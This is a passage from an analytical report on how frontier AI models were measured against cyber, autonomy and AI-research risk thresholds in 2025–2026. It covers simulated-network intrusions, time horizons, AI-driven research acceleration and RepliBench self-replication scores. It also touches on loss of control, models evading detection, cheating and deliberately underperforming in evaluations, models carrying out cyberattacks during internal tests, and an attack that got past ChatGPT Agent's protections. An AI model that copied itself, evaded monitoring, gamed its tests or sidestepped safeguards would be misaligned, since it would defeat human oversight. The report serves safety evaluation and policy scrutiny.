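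GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, according to gentic.news. Shah reports that by mid-May AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The earlier version had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and with so few attempts the increase could be chance. The first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version was more capable. Only about five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, conclusions about the model could already depend on which version was tested.

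### Projecting the 2025 trend

A developer in 2025 could have projected AISI's cyber trend forward to late 2026. Starting from a one-hour horizon in July 2025, an eight-month doubling time gives this horizon 17 months later, in December 2026:

1 hour × 2^(17/8) ≈ 4.4 hours

In February 2026 AISI revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to the website tokenfeed. The table applies the earlier doubling time, the revised one, and one of four months to a one-hour horizon in July 2025.

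| Assumed doubling time | Horizon in May 2026 | Horizon in December 2026 | Horizon reaches 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.4 hours | 4.4 hours | May 2028 |
| 4.7 months | 4.4 hours | 12 hours | March 2027 |
| 4 months | 5.7 hours | 19 hours | December 2026 |

In May 2026 the newer Mythos Preview completed a 20-hour network in 6 of 10 attempts. On the eight-month trend, models would not have reached a 50% success rate on tasks of that length until two years later. For the horizon to grow from one hour to 20 in ten months, it would have had to double about every 2.3 months.

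Part of this gap may come from the comparison itself, because a model with a short horizon can sometimes complete a long task. For example, if the curve that METR fitted for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also applied to cyber, a model with a 2.4-hour horizon would complete a 20-hour task about 15% of the time. The 3 successes in 10 that AISI reported in April are not far above that rate, but 6 in 10 is much harder to explain this way. These results also come from only one network, and its difficulty in hours is an estimate.

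Results also depend on how much computing a model can use. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) on the range, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. A 2025 horizon measured with a lower limit would make the later jump look bigger than it was. But AISI gave several 2025 models the same limit and none completed the network, so a higher limit can't fully explain the jump.

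AISI had described its 2025 estimate of eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so none of this shows that the estimate was wrong. But a developer that used it as a best guess would have badly underestimated the pace of progress. Even the revised estimate of 4.7 months was too long to match that spring's results. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had scored so far above the earlier trend that it was unclear whether reliable forecasting was still possible.

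### The hardened network

After The Last Ones, AISI built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Zero Energy had stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges and none of the deliberate weaknesses planted in them, so a model had to find its own way in.

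On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models had succeeded in every run that finished.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Many headlines quoted the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but the typical run took three times as long. Some coverage also contrasted the five hours with the five months that people had spent on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI's staff spent those months building the range, not trying to break into it.

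The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had never seen a model do on its ranges. Still, 12 successes out of 12 do not prove that a model would always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would get 12 in a row about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

The test conditions made the attack easier. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. The network had automated protection but no security team to notice and respond to an intruder. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although the models had no login details. AISI treats the result as if the attacker already had a foothold inside the company. It plans separate tests of getting in and moving around in the next version.

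*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further limits. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well on the simulated machines, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. This gave the models less to search, but also fewer possible ways in.

The configuration error probably doesn't explain the difference between the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol likely had the same extra access and still failed. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve them.

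AISI could not quantify how much harder Zero Energy was than The Last Ones, a 20-hour network, so the December result can't be placed precisely on the projected trend. But the Astra models reliably completed Zero Energy, which AISI considers significantly harder, when the eight-month trend predicted a 50% chance of success on 4.4-hour tasks.

### The Critical rating

OpenAI had reached its own conclusion before AISI published. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI released the model on 4 September as its first at that level. OpenAI gave both GPT-6.2 models the same rating in November.

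In brief, OpenAI's two criteria for Critical are that a model can exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, and that it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a broad goal. AISI said its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's rating, particularly on the second criterion.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, had found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This differs from AISI's result, perhaps because the two organisations meant different things by "hardened". Zero Energy lacked a security team, had one protection turned off and gave the models extra access, so it was arguably not fully hardened. AISI's runs were also long, and a shorter test could have missed the same ability.

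OpenAI's rating doesn't depend on this disagreement, because meeting either criterion is enough. Gooding reports that GPT-6 Astra found exploitable, previously unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems by itself, which is evidence for the first criterion. AISI's result adds evidence for the second. AISI gave the models only the objective, and the lack of a planted route makes it credible that they devised their own attack. The case for the second criterion is weakest on whether the target was hardened enough.

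Official evidence rarely bears so directly on a developer's conclusion. AISI tested the models that OpenAI had rated, on a task close to the wording of the threshold, and stated whether the result supported the rating. In 2025, it had pooled results for unnamed models.

### How long "not reached" lasts

OpenAI's conclusions went from below High to Critical in less than ten months.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's conclusion on cyber |
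|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High, but expects models to cross it soon |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High because OpenAI could not rule it out |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High, but below Critical |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, before release | Cannot rule out Critical |
| 4 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical |

GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical, and its successor reached that level about two months later. OpenAI's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol was still correct, and AISI's test supports it, since the model never succeeded on Zero Energy. But the conclusion no longer described OpenAI's best model. A finding of "not reached" in a system card therefore applies to a particular model at a particular date, and will probably be a poor guide to the company's newest model within a few months.

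A developer's conclusion that a model is below a threshold can also become outdated, even if the model doesn't change. AISI found that models kept making progress on its cyber ranges as it gave them more tokens. Tokens also become cheaper over time, so an attacker with a larger budget than the original testers might get the model to cross a threshold that it seemed not to reach in testing.

Tests have the same problem. AISI had meant Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". The Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. Because both succeeded in every completed run, the success rate can't show how much further a stronger model has advanced. Zero Energy can still identify weaker models, and time and cost still distinguish the two Astra models.

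### What the tests leave out

Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had people watching for intruders, as real companies may. This difference could matter a great deal, because the ability to avoid detection seems to have improved much less than other skills. In Irregular's tests of single skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion, up from 51%. Even a model that breaks into an unmonitored network every time might therefore be caught if someone were watching. AISI also did not measure whether the models could keep their access or do serious damage once inside, or how much they would help a skilled human attacker.

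AISI switched off the safeguards that are meant to stop attackers from using these abilities in public use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, and an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI has other defences, including monitoring, and gives a more permissive version of Astra only to approved security users. AISI's range results don't show how well any of these safeguards work. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without such controls, are some months behind the best closed ones.

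Attackers can do harm with models below the Critical level. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers often used cheap open models or illegally resold access, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The models let them work faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. Organisations that had left known weaknesses unfixed were therefore already at risk from attackers using models much less capable than those that solved Zero Energy.

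## Autonomy: software work, AI research and self-replication

AI researchers use "autonomy" for several abilities. A model might complete a long software task without help, do enough AI research to speed up the development of its successors, or copy itself to other computers and keep running there. A model may have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it may be able to fix software for hours but have poor judgement about which experiment to run, or be excellent at research but unable to rent a server under a false identity. AI research was the only one of these abilities for which all three leading developers had a formal threshold in 2025.

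### Long software tasks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorted its software tasks by how long experts thought a person would need to complete them. On tasks of more than an hour, the best models succeeded in under 5% of attempts in late 2023 and in 42% on average by mid-2025. The tasks were well-scoped, so the models didn't have to work out what a customer wanted or decide what was worth building.

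In their October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that the longest 50% time horizon had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year. It therefore grew at least 6.7-fold, doubling every 4.4 months or faster. In the February 2026 edition of the International Report, they wrote that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

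The shorter time mostly reflects a stricter standard, probably about 80% success instead of 50%. Progress also looks slower by that standard. In *tdko's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong forum posts, tdo (2025) compared METR's results for OpenAI's o3 and the newer GPT-5. At a 50% success rate, the horizon grew 49%, from 1 hour 32 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes. At 80%, it grew only from 20 minutes to about 25.

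AISI's 42% is a success rate across tasks of different lengths, not a time horizon, so it can only be roughly compared with METR's result for GPT-5. METR's figures imply a curve that predicts 42% success on tasks that take people about 3 hours 20 minutes. The two results agree if AISI's longer tasks would have taken people about that long, but AISI doesn't give their average length. AISI also relied on experts' estimates of how long tasks take and tested only software engineering, while METR timed people on most of its tasks and included machine learning and cybersecurity.

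AISI's result may understate what models could do, because its tests on the public benchmark SWE-bench showed that performance depends heavily on the scaffold. Historically, the newest models with a basic scaffold did not match the best agent built on the previous generation. A company that tested its new model only with a basic scaffold might therefore conclude that the model was less capable than agents already in use.

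Other evidence suggests that public benchmarks overstated models' abilities. Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis in which models' answers shared up to 35% of their text word for word with SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other benchmarks. The models had probably memorised part of the test. On LiveCodeBench Pro, designed to avoid this problem, the best model without outside tools solved 53% of medium-difficulty tasks and none of the hard ones. Another study found that AI-written code ran at least three times slower than human-written code. Memorisation should inflate AISI's results less if AISI kept its tasks private, but a program that passes a test can still be slow or hard to maintain.

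### AI research in 2025

AISI also tested models on simplified AI research tasks, but published the results only as one line on a summary chart. The chart shows average success rates, so a high score would mean that a model had completed most of these simplified tasks, not that it could do most of a researcher's job. AISI doesn't describe the tasks or give a human score. The chart's caption refers readers to the chapter on loss of control for more detail, but that chapter covers self-replication and deliberate underperformance on tests instead.

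Comparisons with the developers' research thresholds must therefore rely mostly on the software results. None of the three leading developers concluded in 2025 that a model had crossed one of these thresholds. OpenAI and Google DeepMind relied mainly on benchmarks in software engineering and machine learning.

Anthropic originally planned to rule out its first threshold, AI R&D-4, by showing that a model failed at software tasks of two to eight hours. By November 2025 this was no longer easy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as about five hours, in the middle of that range.

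In its system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic drew on a survey of 18 staff, mostly heavy users of its coding tool. None thought the model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats. The median estimated productivity gain from the model was 100%, but the mean was 220%, so a few people must have reported very large gains.

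The survey had an advantage over benchmarks because it put the threshold question to people who knew the work. But it covered only 18 people, all employed by the company whose model they were judging. People are also unreliable judges of how they would have done without a model, as the laboratory trial on biology suggested.

AISI's findings support Anthropic's conclusion for the models of mid-2025, because a model that fails more than half the time at well-defined tasks of over an hour could not fully replace even a junior researcher. The findings are less informative about OpenAI's High threshold, which requires a model to be as useful to each researcher as a strong mid-career engineer working as their assistant. A model that fails half the time might still be that useful if it is fast and its mistakes are easy to spot. Google DeepMind's threshold from September 2025 depended on whether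 AI had already accelerated progress, which no outside test of a model could determine.

### Self-replication

A model that can copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control would be much harder to shut down. AISI tests the skills needed for this with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations covering four stages. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

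| Stage | What the model needs to do | Best model's score, third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain weights | Get hold of the files that make up a model | 80% |
| Obtain compute | Get money and access to computers | 84% |
| Replicate onto compute | Set up a working copy on those computers | 46% |
| Persist onto compute | Keep its access to them | 70% |

The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By the second quarter of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time on the same 11. This increase is far too large to be chance, even with so few tasks. The AI Security Institute doesn't explain in the Trends Report why it used only these 11, so the models' average across all 20 could be higher or lower.

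AISI says the top models it tested are best at obtaining compute and money and struggle with replication and persistence. The table gives only the best model's score at each stage. Those scores make replication look like a much greater weakness than persistence, for which the best score is only ten percentage points below the one for obtaining weights. The other four models that AISI charts may have been considerably worse at persistence.

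Someone might multiply the four scores to estimate how often a model could complete the whole process:

0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70 ≈ 22%

This estimate would almost certainly be too high, because it combines the best scores, possibly from different models, and treats an average across several tasks as the chance of completing a stage. A real attempt might require success at every task in the stage. The tasks are also simplified versions of the real actions, and a model outside the laboratory would have to avoid detection throughout. RepliBench measures whether a model can do these tasks when instructed to. AISI thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

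The February 2026 edition of the International Report sounds more reassuring. Bengio and colleagues write that models cannot reliably complete key steps of self-replication, but their examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and GPT-4o (May 2024), are older than the best models in AISI's results.

The models' ages probably explain some of the difference, more for GPT-4o than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AISI's best score rose by at least 55 percentage points in about 27 months, or roughly two points a month. If progress had been steady, a model released in February 2025, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet was, would have been about six points behind one from May 2025. A model released in May 2024, as GPT-4o was, would have been about 24 points behind.

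The rest of the apparent disagreement comes mainly from the word "reliably". The best model AISI tested still failed more than half of its attempts at replication, a key step, so the International Report's conclusion would have been correct with newer examples too. A reader who saw only "over 60%" and "cannot reliably complete key steps" could easily think the two official accounts disagreed.

### Time horizons in 2026

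Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months. They found that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, up from about one hour in March 2025. That increase over 20 months implies a slightly slower doubling time of 4.2 months. The two figures can differ because a fitted trend doesn't have to pass through its first and last points.

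METR had to build harder tasks to get this result. When it measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its existing tasks gave unreliable estimates above 16 hours. The new horizon therefore isn't strictly comparable with those of 2025.

A rough comparison is still possible. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on METR's original tasks, for which the doubling time was 207 days. Over the 470 days from GPT-5's release to the November 2026 update, that trend gives:

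137 minutes × 2^(470/207) ≈ 11 hours

METR's revised tasks put GPT-5 at 214 minutes and the doubling time at 131 days:

214 minutes × 2^(470/131) ≈ 43 hours

Kinniment and colleagues measured 27 hours, which is between these two projections. METR's early 2025 trend was much too slow, but its January 2026 revision was, if anything, too fast.

Cotra's forecasts show how hard it was to judge the pace of progress from a single new result. In January 2026, she expected the longest time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. In March, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. But METR's 95% interval for that estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours, and her original median forecast now looks close to correct.

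The doubling time is probably more reliable than the latest time horizon of 27 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than other experts, by about as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, which would put the latest one anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

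### Whether long horizons carry over to real work

A computer can check the answers to most of METR's tasks. The November update also included work that requires judgement, and models did much worse at it. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is hard when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

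In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI published figures from its own research, estimating that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. If a model with a 27-hour horizon followed the same kind of curve as METR's 2025 models, it would complete about 86% of three-hour tasks. On the same curve, completing 46% of three-hour tasks implies a horizon of about 2.5 hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure.

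Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, emphasises this gap, comparing internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the models' scores on a general capability index. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this difference may come from the estimates, which are extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements. But Naam's basic objection is sound, because a model with a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks clearly cannot be trusted with every 27-hour job inside a company. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a study from the research organisation Epoch AI, similarly found that none of the six models tested on Epoch's own work met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

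Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. On the same kind of curve, the horizon would have grown from about 41 minutes to 2.5 hours in seven months, doubling every 3.8 months, which is close to METR's 3.6. Naam reached the opposite conclusion using a stricter success rate and a shorter period, June to October. OpenAI's researchers may also have given the agents different kinds of tasks as the agents improved. Models almost certainly do much worse on real research than on METR's tasks, but it is much less clear that they are improving more slowly.

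### How much AI speeds up AI research

Two months before it published those success rates, OpenAI announced in the post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An intern is less capable than the strong mid-career engineer in OpenAI's definition of High, so achieving this goal doesn't by itself mean that a model has reached the threshold.

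Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which might be too generous. The share alone is also a poor measure of how much Claude sped up research. If Claude's 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Doubling the speed would require AI to speed up much of the other work too.

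METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment on this kind of help. METR randomly assigned people to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is better evidence than a survey because the researchers measured the results, but it covers one well-defined task and compares two models rather than AI with no AI.

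The most thorough outside study of a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

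Their estimate drew on Anthropic's version of a capability index that Epoch AI developed. Scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. The first would mean that part of the apparent acceleration was not real.

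Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This slightly changes METR's comparison, which used an average over the 19 months to October 2025 as its baseline.

METR's staff also guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they were confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its previous level. Given METR's wide margins, the true effect could be above or below Anthropic's threshold, which is a factor of two.

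### The research threshold in 2026

Anthropic reached several conclusions about AI research during 2026, and they are hard to compare because it also changed the threshold.

| Date in 2026 | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, though Anthropic was finding this harder to rule out |
| August | AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
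| 5 November | METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold |
| A day later | Anthropic as a whole had met it, judging by what it expected from future models |

In August, Anthropic was less certain in private than in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts the company's public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", with the private version that METR read, which gave a best estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

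METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but disagrees with Anthropic about the threshold. Anthropic designed the threshold as an early warning, so a model can cross it while the risk is still low. For the same reason, there is little benefit in arguing over whether the factor is 1.97 or 2. A company this close to the threshold that expects its next models to be better has good reason to act as if it had reached it. Anthropic's November determination followed much the same reasoning.

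The public cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list what was missing. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider who saw it might reach a different conclusion.

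System cards are also poorly suited to detecting this risk, because a model starts helping with AI research when the company's own staff begin using it, which may be months before release. In August 2026 Anthropic was already using an unreleased model, Model 2, heavily to write software and automate engineering work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). AISI's pooled results for released models could not have revealed such acceleration in 2025.

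How worrying a doubling is depends on whether the acceleration continues. Better models could produce more research, which could produce better models. Some economists expect this cycle to stall because experiments also need computing power, which AI can't produce as quickly. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the strongest version of this view is now untenable, since progress roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power. But he still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow progress later, and that the evidence "still could go either way" on whether AI progress would keep accelerating after full automation.

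### Loss of control

In the February 2026 edition of the International Report, Bengio and colleagues concluded that current AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. A system would have to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and stop people from taking countermeasures. Models showed early signs of these abilities, but not yet at the level needed for loss of control.

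This conclusion was reasonable given the evidence available in December 2025. The best models then had time horizons of about five hours on tidy software tasks, struggled to copy themselves in simplified tests, and had not completed a long cyberattack on any of AISI's simulated networks.

The RepliBench scores date from the third quarter of 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. Within a year, the longest time horizon had grown about fivefold, and OpenAI's Astra models could break into AISI's hardest simulated network without help. A model that reliably takes over a network of computers has at least some of the skills needed to install a copy of itself there.

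These results weaken some of the International Report's reasons more than others. Models can now clearly follow a plan for much longer. There is much less evidence that they can evade oversight. Nobody was watching for intruders on AISI's ranges, and Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection. None of these tests measured whether a model could keep operating for weeks while people tried to shut it down. A real escape would also require judgement about unfamiliar situations, which METR found to be models' weakest area.

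Developers' arguments have changed as models have improved. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic still argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it doesn't rely on this alone. It also argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (unintended goals or behaviour) that it doesn't know about, and that its monitoring and security would probably prevent most other kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe. One limitation it lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

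In 2025, METR started to combine different kinds of evidence. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes how it assessed GPT-5 for the risk of catastrophic loss of control before release. Besides measuring the model's abilities, METR used AI to review its written reasoning. This review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, but it also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist intended to show whether the test results could be misleading. METR warned that the approach would need considerable work as models rapidly became more capable.

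An argument that a model can't escape control is easier to check than one that it won't try or that someone would stop it. AISI could test whether a model is able to escape with tasks like those in RepliBench, but the other two arguments depend on how the model behaves outside tests and how well a company's internal security works. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, after incidents that included models carrying out cyberattacks during internal tests.

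The February statement may still be true of today's models, because nobody has shown that one could resist determined efforts to shut it down. But the evidence behind it came from models that are now a year old, and the evidence about their ability to carry out long plans no longer holds. Repeating the statement about a current model would require new results on replication and persistence, preferably from a test in which people try to stop the model.

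## How independent and how reliable the evidence is

Two accounts that agree are better evidence than one only if they come from different measurements that could be wrong for different reasons. Suppose a test misses one dangerous model in five. If an official body and a developer each run such a test, and their errors are independent, both will miss a dangerous model 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the official body is quoting the developer's result, or both use the same faulty method, the figure stays at 20% and the second account adds no evidence.

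### Whose measurements the official accounts contain

Bengio and colleagues mark company sources with an asterisk, and all four documents behind their February 2026 chart of weapons-related benchmarks have one. One of the four is Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, so the chart can't provide fully independent support for Anthropic's conclusion about that model.

The evidence on uplift has the same problem. Bengio and colleagues describe a "real-world uplift study" in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. They cite the same system card, and the study is Anthropic's planning trial. That trial asked only for written plans, so "real-world" overstates what it tested. The trial can't independently confirm Anthropic's decision, because Anthropic used it to make that decision. A separate box on developers' risk assessments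 reports what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind concluded, without testing whether they were right.

An asterisk means only that readers shouldn't count the result twice, not that the result is wrong. Companies can test versions of their models that outsiders never see, and their incentives are mixed. An alarming result obliges a company to pay for stronger safeguards, but it also advertises a powerful model.

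The table separates what official bodies measured themselves from what they took from others.

| Domain | New official measurements | Evidence from elsewhere in the official reports |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | AISI's question sets, protocol tests and studies of novices | The benchmark chart (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google); the uplift study (Anthropic); the virology study (outside researchers) |
| Chemistry | AISI's question sets and one protocol task | The same benchmark chart, whose title also covers chemistry |
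| Cyber | AISI's tasks and cyber range; DARPA's contest | The intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work (Anthropic); public benchmarks |
| Autonomy | AISI's software and self-replication tests | Time horizons for software tasks (METR) |

Cyber has the most independent evidence. AISI wrote its own tasks, DARPA ran its contest separately, and Palisade's estimate of a one-hour horizon used recorded human times instead of expert guesses. Chemistry has the least, since almost all the chemistry-specific evidence comes from AISI.

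On autonomy, the two official accounts are less independent than they seem. The chart of self-replication skills in the February edition uses AISI's data, so it can't confirm AISI's findings. AISI also took its method for measuring time horizons from METR, and Bengio and colleagues cite METR's own results. If METR's method overstates models' abilities by relying on tidy tasks, both accounts share that flaw.

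Even the Trends Report relies partly on evidence from other organisations. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. The lower figure comes from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and the upper one from METR's tasks. AISI later produced its own figures for cyber. It found that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The Trends Report's estimate was therefore probably a little too low for cyber in 2025.

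The two reports also share staff, since AISI supplied nine of the 14 people in the secretariat for the February 2026 edition. Nothing suggests that these staff steered the findings, but people who work together may be slower to point out each other's mistakes in public.

### What official testers gave the developers

Companies also use evidence from governments. AISI tests a model before release and tells the developer what it found. The developer may include those findings in its system card, and the International Report may then cite the system card. A single AISI test could therefore reach the reader three times, each time attributed to a different source. Because AISI doesn't publish its assessments against the companies' thresholds model by model, outsiders usually can't tell when this has happened.

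In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had worked for more than a year with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate its models' abilities in areas such as cyber, chemistry and biology. It also reported working with official testers to try to get past its safeguards against biological misuse.

The clearest official contribution on a named model concerned ChatGPT Agent. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in it and built an attack that got past its protections about half the time, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's post. OpenAI then fixed the flaws. The finding was new and slightly embarrassing for the company, but it concerned the product's security. It had no bearing on whether ChatGPT Agent could help a novice make a biological weapon, the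 question behind OpenAI's decision to treat the model as High.

Official testers therefore gave little public support to developers' main conclusions in 2025 about their own risk thresholds. Anthropic relied on its own tests and on contractors such as Deloitte, and Google DeepMind relied on its own challenges. AISI may have told all three companies privately whether it agreed with them. Its first public comment on a rating in this comparison was in December 2026, about OpenAI's Astra models.

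AISI needs the companies' goodwill to get access, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. There is some evidence that this hasn't silenced it, since it reported breaking the safeguards of every system it tested and, in 2026, published unflattering findings about named OpenAI and Anthropic models. It is harder to judge what AISI chose not to publish. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Official test results should be held to the same standard, but AISI has good reasons for keeping its most dangerous tasks secret, so outsiders have to take part of its work on trust.

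### Other official assessments

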